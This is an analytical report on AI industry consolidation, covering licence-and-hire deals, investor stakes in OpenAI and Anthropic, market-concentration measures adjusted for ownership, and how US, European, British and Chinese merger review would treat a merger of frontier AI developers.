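Three of the eight targets, Inflection, Adept and Character.AI, had trained their own large language models. Inflection was probably the closest of these to the frontier. The CMA found the general abilities of its chatbot, Pi, broadly comparable to those of many competitors. Windsurf and Covariant trained more specialised models, Scale AI prepared data, and Groq and Enfabrica designed hardware. The deals therefore removed at most one developer near the frontier, and it might not have stayed there.

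The first deals look more like rescues than the later ones do. Adept said its original plan would have required a lot of effort to raise money for its models. Inflection had a similar problem, though nobody argued to the CMA that it would have collapsed without the deal. The CMA assumed that Inflection would otherwise have carried on as before, and still concluded that Inflection would not have put much competitive pressure on Microsoft.

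But a judgement about chatbot competition could miss what matters for dominance. Inflection had too few users to restrain Microsoft's products, but it had a talented team and access to a huge computing cluster, which matter more to frontier research than a consumer audience does. An investor willing to fund Inflection for several more years might have kept another serious research group independent. No such investor came forward publicly, so this outcome was unlikely.

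Groq was not failing before the deal. One of its investors had said in 2024 that customers found its chips much faster and cheaper than Nvidia's. OpenAI was reportedly in talks to use them until Nvidia's deal ended the discussions, and it later agreed to buy a large amount of computing capacity from Nvidia to run its models. Groq can still license its designs to others, but the people best able to improve them now work for Nvidia. The senators put Nvidia's share of high-end data-centre chips at about 90%. This is the clearest case of a deal weakening a dominant company's rival. It affected AI developers indirectly, by leaving them one fewer alternative to their main supplier.

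Most of the buyers that develop models were behind the leaders. In 2024 Microsoft depended on OpenAI for its best models, and Amazon's own models trailed the leaders. Meta had fallen behind when it hired Wang, and Google wanted Windsurf's staff because Gemini needed to get better at coding. These deals may have kept the race more even by strengthening companies behind the leader. If a clear leader made such a deal with the developer in second place, it would make the race less even.

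### Whether it could work on a frontier developer

OpenAI's staff nearly brought about a similar result in November 2023, when more than 700 of them threatened to move to Microsoft, which already had a licence to OpenAI's technology. If they had gone, Microsoft would have had both the staff and the licence without negotiating a new deal.

A planned deal would normally need the target's board to grant the licence and give up the company's legal claims. It would also be very expensive, because investors in a healthy developer would expect close to its full value, not just their money back. The value of the OpenAI Foundation's stake in late 2025 implied that the whole company was worth about $500 billion. A deal on Inflection's terms becomes realistic only if a developer's prospects have collapsed, and then the buyer would be removing a weak rival.

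The structure might still help a buyer get around a developer's own safeguards. OpenAI's memorandum with California covers sales of material assets and changes of control, and a non-exclusive licence followed by several hundred resignations is arguably neither. The attorney general could dispute that in court, but the researchers could be working for the buyer before a judge decided.

### Whether tighter rules would hurt start-ups

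Nvidia defends the Groq deal as the American system working to "promote innovation, reward entrepreneurs, and benefit consumers". Investors back risky start-ups partly because a large company may later pay for what they build. If regulators ruled out both mergers and licence-and-hire deals, fewer people might fund new AI companies, which would leave fewer challengers to the largest developers. The best people at a failing start-up will probably leave anyway. Without a deal, they may go to the same large companies, and the investors get nothing.

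This argument is good against a ban but weak against review. The CMA completed its formal investigation of the Inflection deal in about seven weeks and let the deal stand, so the founders kept their jobs and the investors kept their money. Founders can also still sell their companies outright. SpaceX bought Cursor in 2026, and Cognition bought what Google had left of Windsurf. Licence-and-hire deals also don't reward everyone who took a risk. Windsurf's remaining staff were left out until Cognition stepped in.

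Both sides are guessing how much reviews would affect investment. A year-long review could put a start-up with three months' cash out of business, whereas a review of a few weeks would probably deter few investors. The case for requiring a review is strongest when the buyer already dominates its market, as Nvidia does, because a mistake would do more harm and the start-up is more likely to have other offers.

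### Deals that go unrecorded

Any list of these deals leans towards the large and famous ones. Neither of the senators' letters mentions Covariant, even though Amazon announced that deal publicly. In January 2026 Google reportedly made a much smaller deal of the same kind with Hume AI, which works on voice. CMA staff had to spot the Inflection deal themselves, and an authority is less likely to notice one involving ten researchers and no well-known founder. Deals between Chinese companies are also missing, as are approaches that a start-up turned down.

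The sums are uncertain too. The two figures for Groq differ by $3 billion, and the CMA redacted Microsoft's payments in its published decision. Without the contracts, outsiders can't tell how much of a price was for the technology, the people, or the disappearance of a competitor.

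## Cloud and chip companies' stakes, and how many independent developers they leave

A developer that needs more chips than it can afford can sell shares to the company that supplies them. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have each bought shares in OpenAI, Anthropic or both. The two developers remain separate companies, but they now have several large investors in common, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft also train their own models. OpenAI's and Anthropic's independence depends more on what these investors could make them do than on the size of the investors' stakes.

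### One dollar, from investor to developer and back

In a compute-for-equity deal, a cloud or chip company receives shares in an AI developer in return for computing power, or for cash that the developer spends on the investor's computing power. Suppose Amazon pays Anthropic one dollar for shares, and Anthropic spends the dollar renting Amazon's chips. Amazon records that dollar as cloud revenue. If the chips, buildings and electricity cost Amazon 60 cents, it has obtained a dollar's worth of shares for 60 cents. Anthropic gets computing power worth a dollar at Amazon's prices, and Amazon's stake in Anthropic grows. Amazon also keeps a fee on any sales of Anthropic's Claude models through its cloud.

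The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff study of three such partnerships, calls this "circular spending". Staff thought it was one way for cloud companies to limit their losses if a developer failed. One company noted internally that it could resell the infrastructure it built for its partner, or use it itself. At least one cloud company said publicly that it negotiated its investment and its cloud contract separately, but internal documents suggested several of the companies saw the two as linked.

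Broadcom leases chips to Anthropic and will accept up to $42 billion of notes, which are promises to repay, instead of cash for the rent, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. The notes normally carry 9% annual interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter, so $1 billion of rent becomes a debt of about $1.09 billion after a year. The notes give Broadcom no shares, but it bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock in November 2026, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*.

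Anthropic has committed to pay the cloud companies far more than they have invested in it. Amazon has invested about $18 billion, and Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036. Google has invested about $33 billion and is owed at least $121.3 billion by July 2033. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) points out that Anthropic owes these minimums whether or not it uses the capacity, though it pays only as the suppliers deliver it. Most of the money for these payments will therefore have to come from Claude's customers or other investors.

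Circular money mattered more when Anthropic was smaller. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports from the company's listing documents that Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2025. In the first half of 2026, those costs were 55% of its $16.3 billion revenue.

### What each investor holds

The figures for Anthropic come from its 2026 listing documents, mostly as Lichtenberg and Zinner report them. OpenAI has not published listing documents, so its figures come from company announcements, the CMA and AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), a count of signed contracts for computing power.

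| Investor and developer | Money invested | Share held | Votes | Computing power the developer has agreed to buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, OpenAI | Over $13 billion by early 2025 | About 27% in October 2025, before later dilution | No right to appoint a director | $250 billion |
| Amazon, OpenAI | Up to $50 billion | Roughly 6% if paid in full | OpenAI Foundation appoints the board | About $138 billion |
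| Nvidia, OpenAI | $30 billion | Roughly 3.5% | OpenAI Foundation appoints the board | Nvidia chips, largely through cloud companies |
| Amazon, Anthropic | About $18 billion | 14.6% | None | At least $110 billion |
| Google, Anthropic | About $33 billion | 13.4% | None | At least $121.3 billion |
| Microsoft, Anthropic | Total not public | Not public | None on shares bought in November 2026 | At least $44.9 billion |
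| Nvidia, Anthropic | $10 billion in November 2026, plus an earlier investment | Under 1% from the November purchase | None on shares bought in November 2026 | Nvidia chips, largely through cloud companies |

Amazon's and Nvidia's percentage stakes in OpenAI are estimates based on the price of OpenAI's 2026 funding round. Amazon paid $15 billion at the start, and the other $35 billion depended on conditions.

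Microsoft's position at OpenAI used to be much stronger, and OpenAI now has several suppliers large enough to compete for its business. In early 2025 Microsoft had an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's technology, and until that January it was also the only company allowed to supply OpenAI's computing power. It exchanged its exclusive supply right for a right of first refusal on new capacity, then gave that up in the October 2025 restructuring, but kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. OpenAI has signed for about $300 billion of computing power from Oracle, slightly more than it committed to Microsoft in the restructuring. Amazon's contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic total $248 billion, by AIStockWire's count, and subtracting Anthropic's $110 billion leaves about $138 billion for OpenAI.

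Anthropic never depended on one cloud company to the same extent. It buys computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft and sells its models through all three. When it went public in November 2026, it sold $26 billion of new shares at the public price to seven suppliers: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC (Anthropic, 2026). That was a little over a fifth of the money it raised. Google and Nvidia committed $10 billion each, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026).

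Amazon could raise its stake in Anthropic to 23.6% by converting all the loans it made in 2023 and 2024 into shares, Lichtenberg reports. The conversion price is about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, compared with the $83 the public paid. An agreement caps Amazon's holding at 12% and Google's at 14.99%. Each company can waive its own cap, but Amazon chose not to. Amazon's 14.6% stake is already above 12%, so the agreement must count shares differently, probably by including staff options and other shares that Anthropic has not yet issued. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that *Fortune* reported at the offering, Amazon's shares were worth closer to 11% of the company and Google's closer to 10%.

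### Money without votes

Amazon and Google hold Anthropic's Class N stock, which pays the same dividends as other shares but carries no votes. According to Anthropic's registration statement, the shares generally become ordinary voting stock if the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. Such a buyer could then vote the shares but couldn't outvote the founders, who hold a majority of the general vote.

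The investors' contracts give them more influence than their shares do. Google agreed in March 2026 to provide up to $20 billion of further financing, but it can defer some of the money if Anthropic misses revenue targets. Google's share purchase in November reduced the remaining sum to $10 billion. Amazon has promised another $15 billion, in $5 billion instalments, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. These conditions reward Anthropic for growing quickly and for using more of Amazon's chips, and neither investor needs a vote to apply them.

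Anthropic also relies on cloud companies to reach many of its customers. Sales through their marketplaces made up about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic warned investors that the cloud companies can see its prices and commercial terms, and that they may put their own computing needs, or those of competitors they have invested in, ahead of Anthropic's. Amazon has stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and could have to choose between them if computing capacity runs short.

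Amazon also depends on Anthropic. Lichtenberg reports that Amazon booked $62.9 billion in gains on its stakes in private companies in the first nine months of 2026, mostly from Anthropic. Cutting off Anthropic's chips would damage that investment and lose Amazon one of its largest cloud customers, so an open refusal to supply is unlikely. Delivering new chips a few months late would hurt Amazon much less and could still matter a great deal in a close race.

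### What regulators concluded about influence

The FTC ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company to hand over documents in January 2024 so its staff could study how the companies' three partnerships worked and how much influence these gave the cloud companies. Staff had evidence only up to September 2024, when Amazon and Google had invested a fraction of what they have now. Staff did not decide whether anyone had broken the law, and they withheld many details, often including which partnership a finding concerned.

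The FTC found that at least one cloud company had consultation rights, which let it advise its partner on important decisions. At least one partnership effectively stopped the developer from releasing a new model on its own service before offering it through its partner's cloud. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board for a time, and one person sat on both companies' boards for over three years. These are ways to influence a developer, but the FTC also found that the companies varied in how far they used them.

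The exchanges between the companies are more relevant to combination. At least one cloud company had access to its partner's model outputs and planned to train its own models on them. Another arrangement let the partners place engineers in each other's teams, and one company described these employees as the main means of transferring technology. One cloud company described its partnership as a bridge until its own model was competitive. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft could carry on the work because "we have everything". Partnerships can evidently pool some techniques, data and staff without a merger. In these cases, though, the transfer could help a cloud company become a rival, which would leave more developers at the frontier.

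Staff also identified three things for regulators to watch. Cloud companies might give other developers less access to chips, their partners might find it hard to switch suppliers, and the cloud companies might use confidential information against the companies that provided it. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said in its press release that such partnerships can "create lock-in". Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, disagreed with part of the study, and a second commissioner joined him. Ferguson became chair later that month.

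In Britain the CMA had to decide the narrower legal question of whether a partnership amounted to a merger it could review. UK law recognises three levels of control. An investor with material influence can affect a company's policy, one with de facto control can determine it, and one with a controlling interest has full legal control. The CMA can review a deal that moves an investor up a level.

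The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) records that Microsoft accepted it had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019. In November 2023, Microsoft offered jobs to Sam Altman and any OpenAI employees who wanted to follow him, and the next month the CMA began investigating whether Microsoft's influence had become control. In March 2025 it decided that Microsoft had "a high level of material influence" but did not control OpenAI's commercial policy, so there was no new merger to review.

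OpenAI changed its account during the CMA's investigation. It first said that Microsoft had neither material influence nor control. In a later submission, it described Microsoft's position on five critical inputs and gave examples of how Microsoft had used these "potential levers". The CMA removed nearly all the details from its published decision. OpenAI had a reason to deny its dependence at first, but by the time of the later submission it wanted more freedom from Microsoft and so had a reason to stress it.

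The CMA relied particularly on recent changes that made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft for computing power. Microsoft announced the last of these in January 2025, more than a year into the investigation, and the CMA might have reached a different view of the partnership as it stood in 2023. It also could not review the original 2019 investment. It had not thought the deal worth investigating at the time because OpenAI was not selling anything in the UK, and the legal deadline had long passed by the time OpenAI was important. An investor that buys in early enough may therefore never face a review of the influence it gains.

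The CMA closed its two Anthropic cases in the autumn of 2024. It found that it could not review Amazon's partnership because Anthropic's UK sales and the companies' combined share of supply were too small, so it did not need to decide how much influence Amazon had. In the other case, it concluded that Google had not gained material influence. Neither decision is a good guide to the current position. At that time, Amazon had invested about $4 billion and Google about $2.5 billion, according to public figures in the FTC study. The CMA treats computing commitments and distribution agreements as possible sources of influence when they make a developer dependent, and both have grown very substantially since 2024.

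### Counting developers by models, usage, spending and chips

Together, the regulators' findings imply that OpenAI and Anthropic are separate developers under some influence from their investors. Even if that influence is ignored, how concentrated the market is depends on what one counts. Akimitsu provides four of the measures below. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (Costa, 2026) provides market shares by spending, and AIStockWire provides the contracts.

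| What is counted | Date | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models released, by developer | 2025 | About 490 | 20 |
| Use of models on OpenRouter, by developer | July 2026 | 1,149 | 8.7 |
| Cloud infrastructure revenue, by cloud company | 2025 | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Businesses' spending on language models, by developer | 2025 | At least 2,770 | 3.6 at most |
| Signed contracts for computing power, by buyer | November 2026 | About 4,030 | 2.5 |
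| Frontier models released, by country | 2026, to July | About 5,539 | 1.8 |

Counting released models gives a small model the same weight as the largest, so a laboratory that releases ten modest models in a year has ten times the share of one that releases a single, far more capable model. This explains much of the effective number of 20, which is a better measure of how many organisations can build a respectable model than of how many could lead.

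Cheap models do well on the OpenRouter measure, which counts how much customers use each model. Chinese models whose weights anyone can download accounted for about 66% of that use in July 2026. The measure excludes use of ChatGPT and Claude through OpenAI's and Anthropic's own apps.

Measuring market share by spending gives expensive models more weight. A survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures put Anthropic's share of business spending on language models at 40% in 2025, OpenAI's at 27% and Google's at 21%. Squaring and adding those shares gives a concentration index of 2,770. The other 12% could add at most 144 points, if one company had all of it. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, so its ranking deserves some suspicion, but the index is less sensitive to that problem. Moving ten percentage points of share from Anthropic to OpenAI would put OpenAI first but lower the index only to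 2,710.

Contracts for future computing power are the most concentrated of the developer-level measures. OpenAI accounts for $730 billion of the $1.57 trillion in AIStockWire's count and Anthropic for $672 billion, or 89% between them. But the count covers only contracts, so it leaves out the many data centres that Google, Meta and xAI build for themselves. Including that capacity would lower the index, probably by a lot. The totals also include some contracts at their maximum value, which the buyers may never spend.

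Spending and computing power are the better measures of how close the world is to a single dominant developer, because they help show who can pay for the next generation of models. By these measures, there appear to be three or four serious competitors and many weaker ones.

Spending was about as concentrated in 2023 as in 2025, but the leader was different. In 2023 OpenAI had 50% of spending, Anthropic 12% and Google 7%, which gives an index of at least 2,693. Business customers also have more choice than one might infer from an effective number of 3.6, since 81% of the large companies in a January 2026 survey that Costa cites were using or testing models from at least three families.

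### Adjusting the index for ownership

All these measures treat OpenAI and Anthropic as wholly independent of their investors. By contrast, the CMA counted every visit to ChatGPT as Microsoft's when it reviewed the Inflection deal. A method that the economists Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop published in 2000 gives an answer between the two.

Consider a company with a stake in a competitor. If it takes a customer from that competitor, it gains the profit on the sale but loses part of it again through its shares. With a 14% stake it loses 14 cents of every dollar of profit that the competitor forgoes, so it has slightly less reason to compete. O'Brien and Salop express this as a weight, *w*, which is how much a company's managers care about a dollar of the other firm's profit compared with a dollar of their own. For two firms with market shares *a* and *b*, the adjustment adds

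$$w_{ab}\,ab + w_{ba}\,ab$$

to the HHI, where the first weight is how much firm *a* cares about firm *b*'s profit and the second is the reverse.

If an investor with 20% of the market holds a silent 14% stake, with no votes or other influence, in a developer with 25%, the investor's weight is 0.14. The developer owns none of the investor, so its weight is zero. The stake therefore adds 0.14 × 20 × 25 = 70 points. In a full merger, each side values the other's profit as much as its own, so both weights are 1 and the increase is 2 × 20 × 25 = 1,000 points.

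The result changes greatly if the investor still owns only 14% but can dictate what the developer does. For every dollar it moved from the developer to itself, the investor would gain a dollar and lose only 14 cents, so it would run the developer largely for its own benefit. The developer would then act as if a dollar of the investor's profit were worth 1/0.14, or about 7.1, times as much as a dollar of its own.

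| Arrangement between firms with 20% and 25% of the market | Weights | Points added to the HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Silent 14% stake | 0.14 and 0 | 70 |
| Full merger | 1 and 1 | 1,000 |
| 14% stake with complete control | 0.14 and 7.1 | About 3,640 |

By this measure, control with a small stake is worse for competition than a full merger, because the investor bears little of the loss when it weakens the developer. This is a strong argument for separating investors' voting rights from their financial stakes, as Anthropic's non-voting shares do. The effect on competition also depends heavily on whether an investor without votes really has no influence over the developer.

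The actual shares give a similar result. Google has 21% of business spending and Anthropic has 40%, so Google's 13.4% stake in Anthropic would add about 113 points to the 2025 index, compared with 1,680 for a merger of the two. The index would rise from 2,770 to about 2,880, and the effective number of developers would fall from 3.6 to 3.5. If Google's stake is instead taken as roughly 10% of the full valuation, it adds about 80 points. Amazon's own models are somewhere in the remaining 12% of spending, so its stake in Anthropic could add at most 70. If the stakes were purely financial, they would barely change the number of independent developers.

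### The power to withhold computing power

O'Brien and Salop's method covers shares and votes in companies that sell competing products, but much of an AI investor's power comes from other sources. Nvidia, for example, has almost no share of the language model market, so its stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic add almost nothing to the adjusted index. Yet both companies need its chips, and Nvidia can decide who gets the newest ones first.

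A supplier doesn't need to own shares to have this kind of power. SpaceX, which owns xAI, was not among the seven suppliers that bought Anthropic's stock in November. But by October, Anthropic had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing power from SpaceX, much more than under their first deal in May. It expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered everything. Zinner reports that the initial fixed periods end in January and March 2027. After that, SpaceX can cancel with 90 days' notice. A direct competitor could then remove a large part of Anthropic's computing power within three months, yet the ownership adjustment for SpaceX would be zero.

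SpaceX would give up more than $37 billion a year by cancelling, so it would need a very good reason. It might have one if xAI believed it was close to AGI and short of chips. Anthropic's contracts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft look safer for Anthropic because they last for years, but they are also harder for it to leave. Anthropic can cancel some undelivered Microsoft capacity, but otherwise it can end the contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches them and doesn't fix the breach.

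The method also leaves out the effect of the investors' money on market shares. It treats those shares as fixed and tests whether the stakes soften competition between the firms that hold them. If money from Amazon and Google helped Anthropic reach its 40% share, a calculation that treated that share as fixed and counted the stakes only as a loss of competition would omit their main benefit.

### Whether the stakes tie developers together or keep them going

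Shared investors can be seen as a step towards combining the AI developers they fund. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have each invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so each would gain from anything that raised the profits of both, including less competition. They also know a great deal about both companies' plans. An investor in both could help arrange a merger, and would worry less than other shareholders about which side got the better price. FTC staff found that some of the companies they studied had considered the possibility of a cloud company buying its partner outright.

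The investors' interests differ. If OpenAI took a dollar of profit from Anthropic, Amazon would lose nearly 15 cents through its Anthropic stake and gain about 6 cents through its OpenAI stake, leaving it worse off overall. Google has no known stake in OpenAI and competes with it directly, so it would lose if Anthropic's technology went to OpenAI. Amazon would lose if a merged company moved its work to Microsoft's cloud.

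Suppliers also profit from what developers spend on the race. In the contest model, three equal developers together spend two thirds of the prize's value and two spend half, so when two of the three merge, suppliers lose sales equal to a sixth of the prize's value. Suppose one supplier makes a tenth of those sales, keeps 40 cents of each dollar as profit, and owns 15% of each merging developer. It loses about 0.7% of the prize's value in profit on sales and gains about 0.4% through its shares, so it would prefer the two to stay separate.

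That result reverses if all the developers merge. If the supplier owned 15% of each of the three, its shares would gain 10% of the prize, and it would lose less than 3% of the prize from lower sales. The model exaggerates both numbers because its lone developer has no competitors and so spends nothing. Still, investors who profit from selling chips may oppose the early mergers and support the final one. No supplier now holds such a stake in every frontier developer, and Google and Meta don't need to sell one.

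Alternatively, the stakes may have kept more developers competing. Anthropic's revenue in early 2025 could not have covered its computing costs, and OpenAI had turned to Microsoft for money after rejecting a merger with Tesla. Each cloud company had a reason to support a developer that its rivals did not control. Amazon and Google backed Anthropic while Microsoft was closely tied to OpenAI, and over the same period OpenAI's share of business spending fell by almost half. Other investors might have funded Anthropic anyway, but few could also have supplied the chips.

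The record up to December 2026 fits this second reading better. OpenAI and Anthropic both have more suppliers than they did in 2023, they compete fiercely, and neither has become part of an investor's business. But revenue and valuations were rising in those years, and the investors had little reason to use their power.

The founders' majority of the votes protects Anthropic from an unwanted takeover only while the company can pay its bills, so a fall in revenue would test that protection. Its minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft average about $34 billion a year if spread evenly, which is about what it would earn in a year at the rate of early 2026. The $117 billion it kept from its public offering and the accompanying sale of shares would cover those minimums for more than three years, so it is in no immediate danger. If it ran out of money, its suppliers would be among its largest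 creditors.

A cloud company could then offer to cancel what Anthropic owed it as part of the price, which most other bidders could not do. Amazon could probably buy Anthropic without reducing the number of frontier developers, since Amazon's own models are behind the leaders, but a purchase by Google would put two of the strongest developers under one company's control.

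## The record of merger control on AI deals

Competition authorities would have a chance to stop Google from buying Anthropic, or any independent frontier developer from buying another. US law is strongly against mergers between leading competitors. But no authority has yet had to decide on a merger of frontier developers, and nearly all the AI deals known to have come under review since 2023 went ahead.

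### The steps of a US review

The FTC and the Justice Department enforce Section 7 of the Clayton Act, which prohibits any acquisition whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition, or to tend to create a monopoly". The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires companies to notify both agencies before they complete a large deal. A deal worth more than $535.5 million needs a filing whatever the size of the companies, according to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers. One worth more than $133.9 million needs a filing if the companies are large enough. Some kinds of deal are exempt.

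| Stage | What happens | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Filing | Both companies describe the deal and hand over internal documents about competition | They can file as soon as they have a letter of intent |
| First wait | Agency staff look for problems, and the companies may not complete the deal | 30 days, which the companies can restart once |
| Second request | The agency demands data and documents, typically millions of pages | Several months to comply |
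| Second wait | The agency decides whether to sue | 30 days, or longer if the companies agree |
| Court | The agency asks a federal judge to stop the deal | Usually several months, plus any appeal |

Most reviews end with the first waiting period. Companies reported 1,944 deals in fiscal year 2025, according to American Action Forum's *HSR Report Showed Early Terminations Are (Almost) Back* (2026), and only a small minority of deals draw a second request. The agencies can also end a waiting period early if they see little risk, a practice they suspended in 2021 and restored in February 2025.

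A full investigation commonly takes about a year, but the agencies ended their review of Google's $32 billion purchase of Wiz, a cloud-security company, on 24 October 2025, about seven months after Google announced the deal. Reviews may now get shorter because the Justice Department introduced a narrower form of second request and a new model timetable in July 2026. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *Assessing DOJ Antitrust's New, Faster Merger Review Option* regard these changes as friendlier to business.

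The agencies either sue to block a merger or let the waiting period end without ever formally approving it, and they can still sue years later. To block a merger permanently, the Justice Department must show a "reasonable probability" that the merger will substantially lessen competition. The FTC used to bring part of its case before an in-house judge, but it now challenges mergers only in federal court, according to Law360's *FTC's Ferguson*.

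Two developers that agreed to merge could not combine their research before the merger was cleared. They could still sign ordinary commercial contracts, as SpaceX and Cursor did when they trained a model together before the purchase. Between direct rivals, though, such a contract might itself break competition law.

### Reviews in Europe, Britain and China

The European Commission must review any deal between companies whose sales exceed certain thresholds, and a merger of two frontier developers would exceed them easily. A first review takes 25 working days and an in-depth one at least another 90. Small deals often fall below the thresholds. *Google's hidden empire* (Blankertz, Rock and Shaxson, 2025) counts more than 250 acquisitions by Google since 2004, of which the Commission reviewed four. It did not review Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind, which had almost no sales that year. Some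 member states can now call in small deals for review and refer them to the Commission, as Italy did in 2024 when Nvidia bought Run:ai, whose software divides chips among AI tasks.

The Commission is also rewriting its merger guidelines. Its April 2026 draft gives more weight to the benefits of scale and innovation, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *EC Announces Wide-Ranging Reform of Merger Guidelines* (2026). Developers could use that to argue that Europe should tolerate a larger AI company, but the Commission may not be sympathetic if the company is American.

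In Britain, companies don't have to notify the CMA of a merger, but it can open a case on its own initiative. Since 2025 it has been able to review some purchases by very large companies even when the target does not compete with the buyer. A first review takes up to 40 working days, and a second takes about six months.

China's State Administration for Market Regulation has up to 180 days to review a merger, can pause the review, and can require a filing for deals below its thresholds. Its power over OpenAI and Anthropic is limited because neither offers its products in China. It has more power over companies that could lose Chinese customers or suppliers.

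### A hypothetical merger of two leaders

The US agencies' 2023 merger guidelines were still in use in July 2026. Under them, the agencies presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a measure of market concentration, by more than 100 points and either leaves the index above 1,800 or gives the merged company more than 30% of the market. The companies can try to rebut the presumption, and judges often follow the guidelines but aren't bound by them. The agencies previously treated a market as highly concentrated only if its HHI was above 2,500. Linklaters' *Out Over Their Skis* explains that the 2023 proposal returned to the stricter 1982 threshold of 1,800.

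On Menlo Ventures' 2025 spending shares (Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21%), any merger among the three would be far above the limits:

| Merger | Combined share | Rise in HHI | HHI afterwards, at least | Effective number, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 67% | 2,160 | 4,930 | 2.0 |
| Anthropic and Google | 61% | 1,680 | 4,450 | 2.2 |
| OpenAI and Google | 48% | 1,134 | 3,904 | 2.6 |

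The companies' best defence would be that the market is much wider than this and includes Chinese and other models whose weights anyone can download. Such Chinese models had about 66% of use on OpenRouter in July 2026, so OpenAI and Anthropic had at most 34% between them. A merger could have raised the index there by at most 578 points, from 1,149 to 1,727, which is under the 1,800 line. The merged company would have passed 30% only if the two had nearly all the remaining use. By this measure, a merger of OpenAI and Anthropic might not trigger the presumption.

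A judge would probably not accept a single platform as the market. But the companies could ask the judge to include downloadable models in the business market. If many small suppliers provided those models, they would have to make up about 55% of the enlarged market before a merger of OpenAI and Anthropic fell outside both tests. The result would depend heavily on whether the court measured market share by revenue or usage, because free models can be widely used while earning very little.

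Courts consider whether customers treat products as close substitutes and how the industry itself divides the market. Many large companies use or test several families of models, which suggests that they can switch. But businesses that pay much more for Claude or GPT when cheaper models are available evidently don't regard the models as equivalent. The government could also propose a narrower market, such as models capable of long programming tasks, in which the leaders' shares might be higher. The wider-market defence is serious, but today's spending figures would make it difficult to win.

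An efficiency defence would be weaker. The companies would have to prove that the savings were real, depended on the merger, and would outweigh the harm to customers. US courts have not routinely accepted this defence. Pooling chips is the most obvious saving, but Anthropic already rents chips from SpaceX, which owns a competing developer, so it is hard to argue that sharing chips requires a merger. In the contest model, a saving can also make a merger profitable for the companies' owners without benefiting customers.

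The argument that fewer developers would race less recklessly fits this defence badly. A judge in a section 7 case decides whether the merger would harm competition, and would ordinarily count slower development as a harm. The developers would be asking the court to count it as the merger's main benefit.

A company can also defend a merger by arguing that it is failing. It would have to show that it could not pay its debts or reorganise in bankruptcy, and that it had looked for a less harmful buyer and found none. OpenAI and Anthropic are far from that position. If either reached it, the last condition would still be a problem for Google, because Amazon or another company with weaker models might also bid. The defence would be strongest after a collapse in AI investment, when few other companies could afford to bid.

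National security is not a recognised defence under section 7, but it could persuade the federal government not to sue. The developers might argue that only a combined American company could stay ahead of China. The Justice Department sued in January 2025 to stop Hewlett Packard Enterprise from buying Juniper, a rival maker of networking equipment, and settled in June. Officials reportedly argued that a stronger American company would help against China's Huawei. Even if the federal government accepted such an argument, a state that disagreed could still sue.

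The agencies might also accept a merger with conditions. They usually prefer the companies to sell a business that can compete on its own. A merged developer could give a buyer a copy of its model weights, but the buyer would also need researchers and chips to keep the models competitive. Selling one of the two chatbots could restore some competition for users, but it would do little to prevent dominance because both research programmes would remain under one management.

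### What authorities have done with AI deals

The US entries below for 2025 and January 2026, except for the Juniper case, come from the FTC's *Granting of Requests for Early Termination of the Waiting Period* (2026). The entry for Mesh Optical comes from The Next Web's *FTC clears Musk to acquire SpaceX alumni startup Mesh* (2026).

| Buyer and target | What the target makes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
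| Nvidia, Run:ai | Software for sharing chips among AI tasks | The European Commission cleared it in December 2024 |
| Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Juniper | Networking equipment | The Justice Department sued and then settled in June 2025 |
| Alphabet, Wiz | Cloud security | US review ended in October 2025 |
| SoftBank, Ampere | Processors | US review ended in November 2025 |
| Nvidia, Intel (a minority stake) | Processors | US review ended in December 2025 |
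| Marvell, Celestial AI | Optical links between chips | US review ended in January 2026 |
| SpaceX, xAI | Grok models | Completed in February 2026, with no known filing |
| Musk, Mesh Optical | Optical hardware for data centres | US review ended in June 2026 |
| SpaceX, Cursor | Coding tools and models | Completed in August 2026, with no known challenge |

Most of these companies supply AI developers or sell software to businesses. Only xAI was competing to build the most capable general models, and its buyer had no such models. Authorities also left in place the licence-and-hire deals and minority investments they examined, though the Justice Department is still investigating Nvidia's deal with Groq.

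The table is incomplete. The agencies publish a notice when they end a deal's waiting period early, but a deal can also clear without a notice when its 30 days run out. The table therefore overrepresents deals that made the news or whose waiting periods the agencies ended early.

Regulators stopped an important AI hardware deal shortly before the period covered by the table. In December 2021 the FTC sued to block Nvidia's purchase of Arm, whose chip designs many of Nvidia's competitors use, and the companies abandoned the deal two months later. The case shows that the FTC, at least under some leaders, will oppose a large technology merger even when the two companies are not close competitors.

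### Whether SpaceX and xAI had to file

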